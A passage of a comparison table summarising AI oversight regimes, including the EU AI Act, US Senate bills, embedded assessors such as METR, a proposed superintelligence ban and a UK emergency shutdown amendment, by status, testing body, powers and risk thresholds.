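| White House accord | Voluntary; deadlines of 31 December and 31 January | Internal teams and hired auditors, with a review by a board committee | Nothing binding | None |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Developers, for the AI Office; the scientific panel can send alerts | Developers must reduce systemic risks; the Commission may restrict or recall a model | Set by each developer that signs the code |
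| Embedded assessors | Voluntary, since October and November 2026 | METR and others, for the company and, after redactions, the public | Nothing binding | None |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Not law | Department of Energy, for Congress | No release without taking part in testing | None yet; the department would propose rules |
| Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill | Talks stalled in September | Disputed | Reasonable precautions; the government could block a release | In words: "unsafe" |
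| Sanders's proposed ban | Planned in September | Nobody would need to | No superintelligence | Zero, in effect, for superintelligence |
| UK last-resort amendment | Proposed in March 2026 | Ministers, in an emergency | A minister could order a shutdown | None |
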